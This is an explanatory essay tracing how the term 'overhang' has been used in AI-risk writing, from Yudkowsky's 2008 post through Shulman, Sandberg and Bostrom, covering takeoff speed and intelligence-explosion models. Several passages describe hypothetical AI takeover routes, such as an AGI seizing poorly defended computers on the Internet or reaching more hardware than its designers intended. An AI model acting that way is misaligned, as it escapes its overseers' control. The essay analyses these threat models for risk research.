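# How the meaning of "overhang" has changed in writing about AI risk

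## What does "overhang" mean when people write about AI?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), an "overhang" is a surplus of some resource or ability that has built up while an obstacle keeps people from using it, and that they could use quickly once the obstacle is gone. In the earliest known use, from 2008, the surplus was computer hardware. Writers on AI risk later applied the word to training budgets, algorithms, data and the unnoticed abilities of existing models. Since about 2024, the heads of AI companies have also used it for the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Safety researchers who warn of an overhang therefore often mean something different from executives who promise to close one.

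Besides a jutting roof, Dictionary.com's *overhang* lists a neutral sense, an excess or surplus, as of office space, and a darker one, a threat or menace. In finance, a stock overhang is a block of shares big enough to push prices down if it all came to market at once, according to MoneyWeek's *Stock overhang*. A monetary overhang is money that people hold because shortages leave them little to buy. A debt overhang is a debt so large that the borrower cannot raise money even for a good investment. These meanings resemble the AI sense, but the resemblance is no evidence that AI writers borrowed from them.

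### Three questions

Three questions help to take apart a claim about an overhang: what has piled up, what holds it back, and what would release it?

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a wiki page by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, uses the term for a situation in which there is already enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems, but no suitable software. Once somebody writes that software, the owners of the hardware can switch it to AI, so the world probably goes from no powerful systems to a large number of them in one step. For example, if one system needs 1,000 chips to run and companies already own two million suitable chips, they could run 2,000 copies as soon as they had cleared other work off the machines. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world in which the software comes first and the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would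 stay rare for a while.

How fast the surplus is released matters as much as its size. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman considered a rule that limits how much computation AI companies may use to create a model. Stein-Perlman argued that such a rule leads to a later burst of progress only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. There is no burst if the government lifts the limit in small steps, or if companies resume at their old pace.

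### Training, inference and algorithmic progress

In writing about AI, "compute" means computation considered as a resource. AI companies need it for both training and inference. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress and the public, defines training as the process by which a model learns to perform tasks from massive, diverse datasets. Inference is the use of the trained model on new data, such as when it answers a question.

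Training a large model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 post estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI), and that running it took about 8. If so, the machines that trained GPT-4 could afterwards have run about 1,250 copies. These figures are guesses, but even if the true number of copies were ten times smaller, it would still be about 125.

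The same commenter argued that the mismatch grows with the size of the model. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train, because developers usually also train it on more data, but only about three times as much to run. If developers use nine times as many chips for training and each copy needs three times as many to run, the training chips could run three times as many copies.

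Companies can also use spare inference capacity to let the model compute for longer on each task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this had become widespread among developers by February 2026. It leaves less capacity for running more copies of the model. If each task takes ten times as much computation, the same chips get through a tenth as many tasks.

Progress in AI comes from better hardware and from better methods. Better methods, or algorithmic progress, let developers reach the same result with less compute. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, gives an example from outside AI of how much methods can contribute. Between 1988 and 2003, a benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000. A calculation that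 took 82 years in 1988 would therefore have taken a month on 2003 hardware with the old methods, and about a minute with the new ones.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 after two years at the slowest rate, and two or three at the fastest.

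Algorithmic progress also makes it hard to say when there is "enough" hardware. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo "compute overhang"* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) argued that it isn't useful to say that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. Very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, the commenter reasoned, so the claim is meaningful only relative to the methods people have. Another commenter objected that it still matters how likely researchers are to find much better methods soon. Both points seem right, and they imply that an estimate of an overhang needs to include a date and an assumption about methods.

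### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Much of the interest in overhangs comes from an argument about the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call takeoff "hard" or "fast" if this period is short, and "soft" or "slow" if it is long.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next, could make takeoff short. Developers already routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is not yet an explosion, which would require each better system to speed up work on the next by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

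An overhang, by contrast, is a stock. Using it up produces a jump, and the size of the stock limits the jump. In the example of the two million chips, copy number 2,001 needs new chips. An intelligence explosion has no such fixed limit, though a shortage of chips or energy might limit it. The two could also occur together. The LessWrong wiki describes a case in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities, needs only a small fraction of the available hardware. This could lead to an intelligence explosion or a massive increase in the number of AGIs. If their owners put the additional AGIs to work on AI research, they could help cause an intelligence explosion.

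Writers also disagree about when takeoff starts. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post recalled that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hard and soft takeoff as happening after people build AGI, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks takeoff begins earlier. A surplus of hardware that exists years before AGI can therefore matter directly to takeoff in Christiano's sense, but it matters in Bostrom's sense only if it lasts until AGI arrives.

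### How the answers change from use to use

With these concepts in hand, the main uses of the word come down to a sentence each:

- In a hardware overhang the machines for many powerful AI systems exist, the software does not, and writing it releases the surplus.
- "Compute overhang" is sometimes a synonym for that, but since about 2023 it has often meant that companies could quickly scale up their largest training runs if they wanted to and the law allowed it.
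- An algorithmic overhang is room to get much more out of existing hardware, and what is missing is the discovery of better methods.
- Inference overhang refers to the capacity to run a model in many copies, or with much more computation per task, which becomes available once somebody has trained the model.
- A data overhang consists of existing information that AI systems have not yet learned from or used well, for want of access or of suitable methods.
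- In the hidden-ability sense, a capability overhang is a set of abilities that a trained model has but that nobody has found, until someone draws them out with better prompts, tools, extra computation or light further training (researchers call this "elicitation").
- In the adoption sense, which OpenAI used in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a capability overhang is the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them, and it closes as people gain access and learn to use more.

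How suddenly a surplus might come into use depends on the obstacle holding it back. If the obstacle is a missing discovery, the surplus could come into use with little warning, because nobody can schedule a discovery. If it is a limit on training, a government can choose when the limit ends. An adoption gap closes one user or workplace at a time, and the idea doesn't imply a jump. Writers' views on whether the release is good also vary with the obstacle. Stein-Perlman thought an overhang was bad for safety because it would make progress faster, while OpenAI wants people to use the surplus as soon as possible.

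The same phrase can also hide a change in what keeps the hardware from being used. On AI Impacts' 2018 page, a "hardware overhang" exists because nobody has written the software. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger used the phrase for what might build up if chips kept improving during a temporary ban on AI progress. The obstacle there is a law, and repealing it is enough to release the surplus.

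People in the field have noticed the confusion. When Stein-Perlman asked some friends in early 2023 what "hardware overhang" meant, their answers differed. The most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists, which Stein-Perlman did not consider a useful concept. A commenter then listed seven things they used "compute overhang" to mean, including the chance that a small group far from the leading laboratories makes a breakthrough, and added that there were probably others. Stein-Perlman advised avoiding the term or defining it every time.

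### What counts as evidence for the history of a word

A word's earliest known use is usually not its first use. Merriam-Webster's *Overhang* dates the noun to 1853, but in a general note on such dates, Merriam-Webster cautions that they mark only the earliest written or printed use its editors have found, and that many will change.

Such changes are common. Williams (2023), in *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary*, compared about 96,000 entries that appear in both the dictionary's 1989 edition and the revision that began in 2000. Of the entries revised in the early 2000s, 38 to 44 per cent were given an earlier first date, and 84 to 88 per cent of those shifts were of less than fifty years. That is a small correction for a centuries-old word, but the AI senses of "overhang" are less than twenty years old, and a post from even one year earlier could change who gets the credit. The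 2008 date could be revised in the same way.

*Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* (2020), a note on the etymology site Wordorigins, points out that historians can occasionally date the coinage of a technical term precisely, because scientific writers tend to remark on terms that are unfamiliar to their colleagues. A post that introduces a phrase as new is therefore better evidence of its origin than one that uses it in passing, since readers of the second post may already have known the phrase from conversations or emails that nobody kept.

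The primary sources for the AI senses of "overhang" are mostly forum posts, wiki revisions and company documents. A forum post shows how one person used the word on one day, and the comments show whether readers understood it the same way. A company document shows the company's official wording on a given date, but seldom where the company got the word.

The date on a wiki page can make an old definition look recent. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* was last edited on 30 December 2024, but the revision history shows that this edit only changed a capital letter and replaced "refers to" with "is". Almost all of the other recent changes to the text date from October 2012, and the page is older still, since it had already reached version 1.22 by 9 October of that year.

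A search for the word will also miss people who gave the same idea another name. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, describes companies in which AI has made a few small teams ten to a hundred times more productive while the organisation as a whole struggles to benefit. This closely resembles a capability overhang in the adoption sense. It is evidence about the problem, but the title uses the word "gap" and shouldn't be counted as another use of "overhang".

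## Where did "hardware overhang" come from?

The earliest known use of "hardware overhang" in writing about AI is in *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on 2 December 2008. The post was part of a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, an event the two called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the exchange in a book.

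Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a hard takeoff was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the procedures it thinks with and then uses the improved ones for the next rewrite. He thought this process would either stall or accelerate rapidly, and that steady improvement was unlikely. Much of *Hard Takeoff*, however, is about other possible causes of a jump, including better hardware, which Yudkowsky called "in some ways the least interesting factor here".

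### The overhangs in *Hard Takeoff*

Yudkowsky began with what he called a "resource bonanza". He imagined an AGI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take another fifty years. It then studies the code of operating systems and routers, and takes over "all the poorly defended computers on the Internet". It might also get computing power legally, by finding paid work and renting machines with the money.

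How much the extra machines help depends on the software. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make self-improvement only ten times faster for an AI between a brute-force chess program and a human. The fifty years of planned changes would take five. But each improvement would also apply to 10,000 times as much hardware, and so would do more to speed up the next. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself.

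Yudkowsky first uses the word "overhang" a little later, to describe "a subtler sort of hardware overhang". Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, whereas neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of 20 million. The brain uses a great many neurons at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallelism only compensates for their slowness, and that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a human, even with less total computing power.

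This is the weakest part of the post. The ratio compares clock cycles with nerve impulses, but one useful step of thought may take many cycles. If it took a million, the advantage would shrink from 20 million-fold to 20-fold. A commenter called Yudkowsky's account of the brain "patently false" and compared the brain's parallelism to that of graphics chips. Later events support the commenter, at least on hardware, since the chips most widely used for AI are graphics chips, which get their power from doing many calculations at once.

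Yudkowsky then called the fast processors "another kind of overhang". Hardware was so far ahead of AI theory, he wrote, that people had very fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking, and "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". This comes closest to the definition AI Impacts published ten years later. But Yudkowsky was thinking of the speed of thought. At a speed-up of 100,000, a year's thinking would take about five minutes. Later writers put more weight on the number of copies the hardware could run.

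He then added "a still subtler kind of overhang", the "human failure to use our gathered experimental data efficiently". He gave it one sentence and no example, but the surplus here is information, so the word already applied to more than hardware in the earliest known text.

The obstacles in these cases have little in common. The imagined AGI has to get past owners and security software to use the internet's computers, while people don't use fast processors for thinking because they don't know how. Yudkowsky also declined to estimate how large or fast any of the jumps would be, and said he would stick to qualitative predictions. A commenter objected that without numbers, Yudkowsky could not claim that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

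### Was the phrase already in use?

"A subtler sort of hardware overhang" reads as if readers already knew of a plainer sort. Yudkowsky neither defined the phrase nor put it in quotation marks, and although a reader later asked in the comments what "FOOM" stood for, nobody seems to have asked what an overhang was. But the plainer sort could be the resource bonanza he described a few paragraphs earlier, in which case he may have been naming it in passing. Readers could also have understood him without having met the phrase before, because "overhang" is an ordinary word for a surplus.

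SL4, an older mailing list about superhuman AI, is an obvious place to look for an earlier use. A search aimed at the list returned none of its pages, so it remains unclear whether people there used the phrase.

The underlying idea is easier to trace. In an exchange on the Extropians mailing list from about 2001, *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, one participant pointed to the falling price of computer boards and was "relatively certain that when the software is ready, hardware won't be the problem". The person replying thought AI would need special-purpose hardware. A message from about 2002, *Re: Singularity and AIs*, also warned readers not to "assume hardware is a given". These people were arguing about whether there would be surplus hardware and had not yet drawn conclusions about its effects.

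Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made the overhang argument in *Whole Brain Emulation* without using the word "overhang". Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a software model so faithful that it behaves like the original. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, they wrote, researchers will probably emulate increasingly complex animals first, and society will have time to adapt. If the last obstacle is the resolution of the scans, the interpretation of the images or the modelling of neurons, "a relatively sudden breakthrough is possible", because there will already be enough computing power to move rapidly from simple organisms to complex ones.

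Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, put a similar idea into mathematical terms on 22 November 2008, ten days before *Hard Takeoff*. His post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, concerns a project that uses emulated researchers to make emulations cheaper to run. Let *s* be the researcher-years that have gone into the work so far, *h* the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Since research makes emulations more efficient, *e* depends on *s*. Research then accumulates at the rate

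ds/dt = h × e(s)

In the simplest case, *e* grows in proportion to *s*, and the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. Ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long, so a project that had been doubling its stock every year would double it about every five weeks. If efficiency gains become harder to find, so that *e* grows more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last, though more hardware still helps. Shulman concluded that the return on better software grows with the hardware base, so that improvements which diminishing returns might cancel out on a small base can lead to an intelligence explosion on a large one.

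Hanson replied that cheap emulations would make a firm rich, but the wealth would give it no special advantage in finding still cheaper ones, because anyone else with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that only the first project would know how to build cost-effective emulations, so it would get far more research for its money than its rivals. They disagreed about whether one project would pull ahead, but a large stock of hardware could speed up research even if several projects shared it.

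### Why a late arrival could be a sudden one

Shulman then worked on a more general version with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a paper for a philosophy and computing conference in Munich, started from a forecast by several well-known writers. They predicted that processing power beyond that of the human brain would be cheap within a few decades. Researchers would probably then develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

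One of those writers, the roboticist Hans Moravec, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that progress in AI tends to keep pace with researchers' access to faster machines. He predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Critics of the forecast usually objected that researchers could have a powerful computer and still not know how to program it.

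Sandberg summarised the talk a day later in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). "Singularity" here means the arrival of AI that goes on to surpass humans. He conceded to the critics that, although better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, better software had often produced bigger jumps. He also noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

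He and Shulman drew a new conclusion about the speed of takeoff. They assumed that an AI can do more with more hardware, because it can run faster, think more powerfully or exist in more copies. If hardware is the bottleneck, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as a project can afford a computer large enough to run it. That AI will take up nearly the whole machine, leaving little room for more copies, so any intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

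If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving after it has become good enough. When researchers finally have the software, running it takes only a fraction of the hardware they can afford. Sandberg, who put the term in quotation marks, wrote that they then have a "hardware overhang" and can immediately run many copies of the software, or a faster or bigger version.

Suppose, for example, that a project has $1 billion to spend on hardware, and that the amount of hardware a dollar buys doubles every two years. In year 0, the money is just enough to run one copy of a human-level AI. By year 10, after five doublings, the same sum buys enough hardware for 32 copies, at about $31 million each. If the software is not ready until then, the project can run 32 copies from the first day, rather than the one it could have run in year 0.

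The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. A twenty-year delay gives 1,024 copies, while a ten-year delay with hardware that doubles only every four years gives fewer than six.

In year 10, $1 billion buys hardware for 32 copies whether the software is new or ten years old, so the delay doesn't create any extra hardware. But people lose ten years in which they could have learned how the AI behaves while living with one copy, then two, then four. The world with the early AI may well be further ahead by year 10, since the copies have had time to do research, but it got there more gradually.

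Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". Sceptics who think human-level AI is far off because the software is difficult therefore cannot take much comfort from the delay. Sandberg worried that after a long run of disappointments, most societies would be unprepared for a sudden success, and that whoever succeeded first would be tempted to compromise on safety.

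He considered slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, but asked who would want to do that. He also considered solving the software problems sooner, which he presumed would be very hard. A third option was to speed up brain emulation so that it arrived while hardware was still scarce, but that could backfire. If neuroscience turned out to be what delayed emulation, emulation would have its own hardware overhang.

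Besides the danger from the 32 copies, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that cheap hardware increases the number of organisations that can afford to build a superhuman AI. In the example, a group would need $1 billion to run one copy in year 0, but only $31 million in year 10. In the paper's worst case, anyone could create such an AI on a personal computer.

### Would researchers leave the hardware idle?

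The example assumes that the computing power needed to run one copy stays the same for ten years while hardware improves. But researchers tend to use what they can buy. LessWrong's wiki notes that large AI projects can grow to fill the available hardware, for instance by searching more deeply, as chess programs do, or by running many operations in parallel on huge databases, as IBM's Watson did to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If 32 times the hardware lets researchers reach human level with a cruder program that needs all of it, they will probably write that program first, leaving no hardware for a second copy on the first day.

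That would not get rid of the surplus entirely, because the crude program is wasteful. If somebody finds a way to run it on a thirty-second of the hardware, there will again be room for 32 copies. The improvement may come quickly, since researchers would have a working program to study and an AI to help them. But the jump would come after the first human-level AI, so people would have at least some warning.

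Hardware also helps researchers find better software. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster machines let them run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time. The longer hardware improves, the more likely researchers are to find the software they need. In 2010, Sandberg could reasonably have replied that a billionfold improvement had not yet been enough, but that reply is less persuasive now because developers have since made large gains by training models on ever more hardware.

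The other half of the argument is dated too. Sandberg assumed that a project limited by hardware would have little left over for extra copies, which holds if running an AI takes most of the hardware. But today's models, such as GPT-4, need far more hardware for training than for running a single copy. So even if training an early AI took all the available hardware, that hardware could then run many copies of it.

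A late but smooth takeoff may not be so hard to defend. Hanson had already described something like it in 2008. He expected most of the savings in the cost of emulations to come from many small improvements, and found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. If the software for human-level AI also comes in many small pieces, each useful on its own, people will use the hardware gradually, and the takeoff can be late without being sharp. Sandberg's conclusion requires that a large part of the benefit depends on the last missing piece, and his evidence that progress had been slow does not establish that.

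Even 32 copies on the first day would not amount to an intelligence explosion unless they sped up AI research, which may be held back by shortages of other things. Sandberg later listed possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including investment, the gathering of data through experiments and the complexity of software. The list appears in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which was published by IEET, a technology think tank. The article set out to refute the case against such an explosion.

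*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) turns one of these limits into a formal condition. In its model, σ measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, φ how much past progress helps or hinders further progress, and λ how strongly progress responds to more research effort. If σ is greater than 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder, and better software alone can cause an explosion as long as φ + λ > 1. If σ is less than 1, it can do so only if φ > 1. That condition is very demanding, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI copies.

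An overhang would ease the shortage for a while. The project in the example could run 16 copies on half of its hardware and keep the other half for experiments. Once all the hardware was in use, more thinking would leave less hardware for experiments, and σ would matter again.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that software advances alone could cause an explosion. It also gives a reason why existing hardware matters so much. Developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This supports Shulman and Sandberg's emphasis on the stock of machines at the moment of the breakthrough, but it does not show that the breakthrough itself will be sudden.

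### From a talk in London to a wiki and a philosophy journal

In April 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, used the phrase in a talk at an event held by Humanity+ UK, a group interested in using technology to enhance humans. David Wood, in *Future technology* (2011), quoted him as saying that hardware keeps improving every year that the AI algorithm remains unsolved, "creating a massive hardware overhang". Tallinn said the first AI would probably run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence", and would also find "an Internet worth of computers to take over".

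Tallinn thus combined the hardware surplus that builds up while researchers look for the software, as in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, with the seizure of other people's machines, as in *Hard Takeoff*. Either could happen without the other. An AI could take over computers even if it arrived before a surplus had built up, and a project could use a surplus to run many copies on its own machines without seizing any others. Tallinn's "several orders of magnitude" also implies a long wait. If computing power doubles every two years, even a thousandfold increase (three orders of magnitude) takes about twenty years.

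*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) also equates a hardware overhang with a hard takeoff through abundant available hardware. A footnote questions whether such a takeoff could be gradual, because an AI that can reach more hardware than its designers intended could probably reach much or all of the world's hardware at once. This argument is about computer security, and it could be true even if the designers' own machines had no spare capacity.

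The meaning began to change almost as soon as the phrase reached a wider audience. Tallinn spoke of an overhang that the first AI would find, but Wood introduced the quotation by writing that AI researchers were "already sitting on" a huge one. In 2014 a reader commented that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already allowed for Tallinn's overhang in his forecasts. The reader then described "another computer overhang", the computing power people leave unused on their desktops, and thought it might delay the singularity by giving manufacturers less reason to build faster machines.

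Wood's post ended with the example of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 6, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. He offered it as a warning about underestimating new technology. In 2018, the website 33rd Square cited Wood for the claim that the test was an example of a hardware overhang. The bomb did contain an unnoticed reserve of energy, but the test didn't involve a stock of computers waiting for software.

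LessWrong's wiki used the term differently. Its entry "Computing Overhang", which an editor named pedrochaves revised in October 2012, applies the term wherever "new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before". This definition doesn't require the hardware to have improved while researchers waited, or to have been idle. The entry's main example, the production-planning problem, is a task that computers could already do.

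The difference matters if, for example, the first human-level AI needs an entire data centre and a year later somebody finds an algorithm that gets the same results with a thousandth of the machines. Sandberg would see no hardware overhang when the AI arrives, because there is no room for more copies. By the wiki's definition, there is a computing overhang a year later, when the new algorithm makes room for a thousand copies.

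LessWrong's editors also argued that the surplus might already exist. Estimates at the time put the computing power needed for whole brain emulation at least a decade away. But the brain did not evolve to be easy to copy in software, so its algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI. Better algorithms might therefore need much less hardware than an emulation would, though this argument includes no estimate of how much less.

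The entry's only reference is to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote for a 2012 academic collection, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. The citation's place at the foot of the page isn't evidence that they supplied the wording of the wiki's definition. In LessWrong's revision history, a September 2020 edit has the note "copied over citation", so the citation may well have come from an older version of the wiki.

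By 2014 the term had appeared in *Think*, a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) names "computing overhang" and recursive self-improvement as two factors that could make the transition from human to machine control sudden, and then explains what a computing overhang is. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, brought the idea to many more readers.

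## What did Bostrom and AI Impacts mean by it?

In *Why we need friendly AI*, published in spring 2014, Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser used the phrase "computing overhang" for the hardware surplus that Shulman and Sandberg had described. Later that year, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called it a "hardware overhang" and made it part of a general account of how fast an AI might improve.

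In chapter 4 Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He called this transition a slow takeoff if it took decades or centuries, a moderate one if it took months or years, and a fast one if it took minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff improbable, although he admitted that no change this large had ever happened as quickly as even a moderate takeoff would. He expected AI to be different partly because of overhangs.

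### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom based his argument on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort, so it is high when a lot of effort produces little improvement. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance falls to a tenth, the system improves twenty times as fast.

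These numbers are only illustrative. Bostrom called the relation "merely qualitative" as long as nobody has specified how to measure intelligence and effort. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, Benthall (2017) also objected to the lack of units. One reader wondered why the relation should be a quotient, since Bostrom had introduced it only as some function that rises with effort and responsiveness. The relation can't be used to predict how fast a takeoff would be, but it shows that progress could speed up either because people or machines put in more effort or because, as with an overhang, the same effort starts to achieve more.

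If recalcitrance is constant, and the AI itself supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall replied that recalcitrance may rise as the system gets more intelligent, because it makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one. If *I* is intelligence, and effort and recalcitrance both rise with it in a straight line, the rate of change is

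dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. As *I* grows, *b* and *d* matter less and less, and the rate settles at *a*/*c*. The AI then improves by about the same amount every year, and there is no explosion.

Bostrom did mention this possibility, although Benthall wrote that he did not. Bostrom noted that people often make the easiest improvements first, so that recalcitrance rises, and he thought a fast takeoff could still happen if effort grew quickly enough. Their disagreement is over how much harder improvement gets, and when. An overhang would affect when this happens, because it would make improvement unusually easy for a while just after the AI reached human level.

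### Why idle hardware would make improvement easy

Bostrom considered three things that people could improve in an AI that had just reached human level: its algorithms, its content (roughly, what it knows) and its hardware. He found it hard to predict how difficult it would be to improve the algorithms. But even if that were very difficult, he argued, the AI could still improve quickly if hardware was easy to add.

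More computers can run more copies of the AI, and faster computers can run each copy faster. Bostrom was less sure that extra computing power would improve the quality of the AI's thinking. He noted that more copies should help at least with work that is easy to divide, but would have to coordinate to deliver their full benefit. A thousand copies could check a thousand pieces of code at once, but might not solve a problem that is too hard for any one of them.

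Most of these gains become available only when the software reaches human level. Before that, more machines would just run more copies of a program that can't do the work. Afterwards, each copy is another worker, and funders have a reason to pay for it. Suppose that programmers need a year to make the AI 10 per cent more productive by improving its code, while a manager can double the number of copies in a week by renting more machines. The manager gets far more improvement for far less effort, which is what low recalcitrance means. Once the project has rented every suitable machine on the market, the next doubling has to wait for new chips, and recalcitrance rises.

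How far a project could expand in this way depends on how much hardware one copy needs. Bostrom estimated that if the AI runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would be enough to scale it up by a factor of thousands. If it needs a $100 million supercomputer, scaling it up a thousandfold would cost about $100 billion. He also expected a large expansion to push up prices. In a competitive market, investors would bid for computers until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy earned. Further growth would depend on new factories and better chips, which normally take several years.

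Bostrom introduced the term "hardware overhang" only at the end of this analysis. He used it to mean that, when people create human-level software, there may already be enough computing power to "run vast numbers of copies at great speed". This combines the many copies in Shulman and Sandberg's argument with the fast thinking that Yudkowsky had emphasised in *Hard Takeoff*. Bostrom put no figure on "vast", but he thought the project might easily increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude by buying more, depending on how little it had been using.

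That condition widens the meaning. Shulman and Sandberg's surplus builds up over years while researchers look for the software. Bostrom's could also exist because a project was small or thrifty and had never tried to buy machines that were already on the market. He conceded that the first human-level AI might instead come from a large project using supercomputers that nobody can cheaply multiply, after Moore's law has run out. Partly for that reason, he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

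### "Content overhang"

Bostrom used "content" to mean the parts of an AI's software outside its core algorithms, such as stored perceptions, libraries of specialised skills and factual knowledge. One of his examples was TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted information from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagined a distant descendant that reads about as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old. It would think much faster than an adult but know much less, so its general problem-solving ability might be about human level. Within a few weeks it would master everything in the Library of Congress and know far more than any human, even though nobody had improved its algorithms.

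In his summary, Bostrom called this a "content overhang". The surplus is what people have already written and recorded, for example on the internet. Bostrom said explicitly that the jump happens only if the AI reaches human level without having had access to this material or without having been able to digest it. The AI also needs enough memory to keep what it reads. Bostrom thought an AI would probably have enough, but that brain emulations might inherit human limits and need modification first.

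Bostrom also named an "algorithm overhang", meaning algorithmic improvements that people have already designed but the system does not yet use. He thought this less likely, but in a note he suggested neural networks as a possible example. Researchers shelved them after inventing them because computers were too slow to run them well, and they began to win contests once fast graphics chips were available. In that case the algorithms existed before the hardware needed to run them well, which is the reverse of a hardware overhang.

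Overhangs matter again at a later stage, which Bostrom called "crossover", when the AI supplies most of the effort to improve it. He thought its intelligence could then double within seconds in some scenarios, if the gains came from better algorithms or from an overhang of content or hardware. Each doubling would take longer if it required new computers or factories. But rapid doubling would also quickly use up an overhang. For example, an AI that starts with a thousandth of the hardware within its reach, and doubles its share each time, will have all of it after about ten doublings.

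### The effect on risk

In chapter 14 Bostrom gave the overhang as one argument against faster progress in hardware. When chips improve quickly, programmers have less time with each generation of machines, so they are less likely to find the right program on the first machines that could run it. If they find it six years after such machines appear, hardware that doubles in power every two years will be 8 times as powerful as necessary, while hardware that doubles every year will be 64 times as powerful.

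Bostrom thought a larger overhang would leave people less time to respond during the takeoff. He also thought that limiting the number of computers a dangerous AI can reach would be less likely to contain it, because the AI would need fewer of them. A larger overhang would also help small projects compete with large ones, which he considered a danger if large projects are more likely to keep their AI under control.

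Bostrom saw one advantage in a faster takeoff, since it makes a single decision-making authority for the whole world more likely to emerge, and such an authority could prevent dangerous conflicts afterwards. He tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress was undesirable on balance, but doubted that anyone could do much about it.

### What the first readers made of it

A weekly LessWrong reading group reached chapter 4 of the book in October 2014. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the organiser laid out Bostrom's case for a fairly fast takeoff as a ten-step argument, but did not think it succeeded.

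One participant measured the overhang as the number of spare copies of a program that a machine can run. For example, if YouTube only just runs satisfactorily on an 80486, an old Intel processor, then a machine with ten of these processors can run ten copies and has a hardware overhang of nine. Counting the spare copies requires first deciding what "satisfactorily" means.

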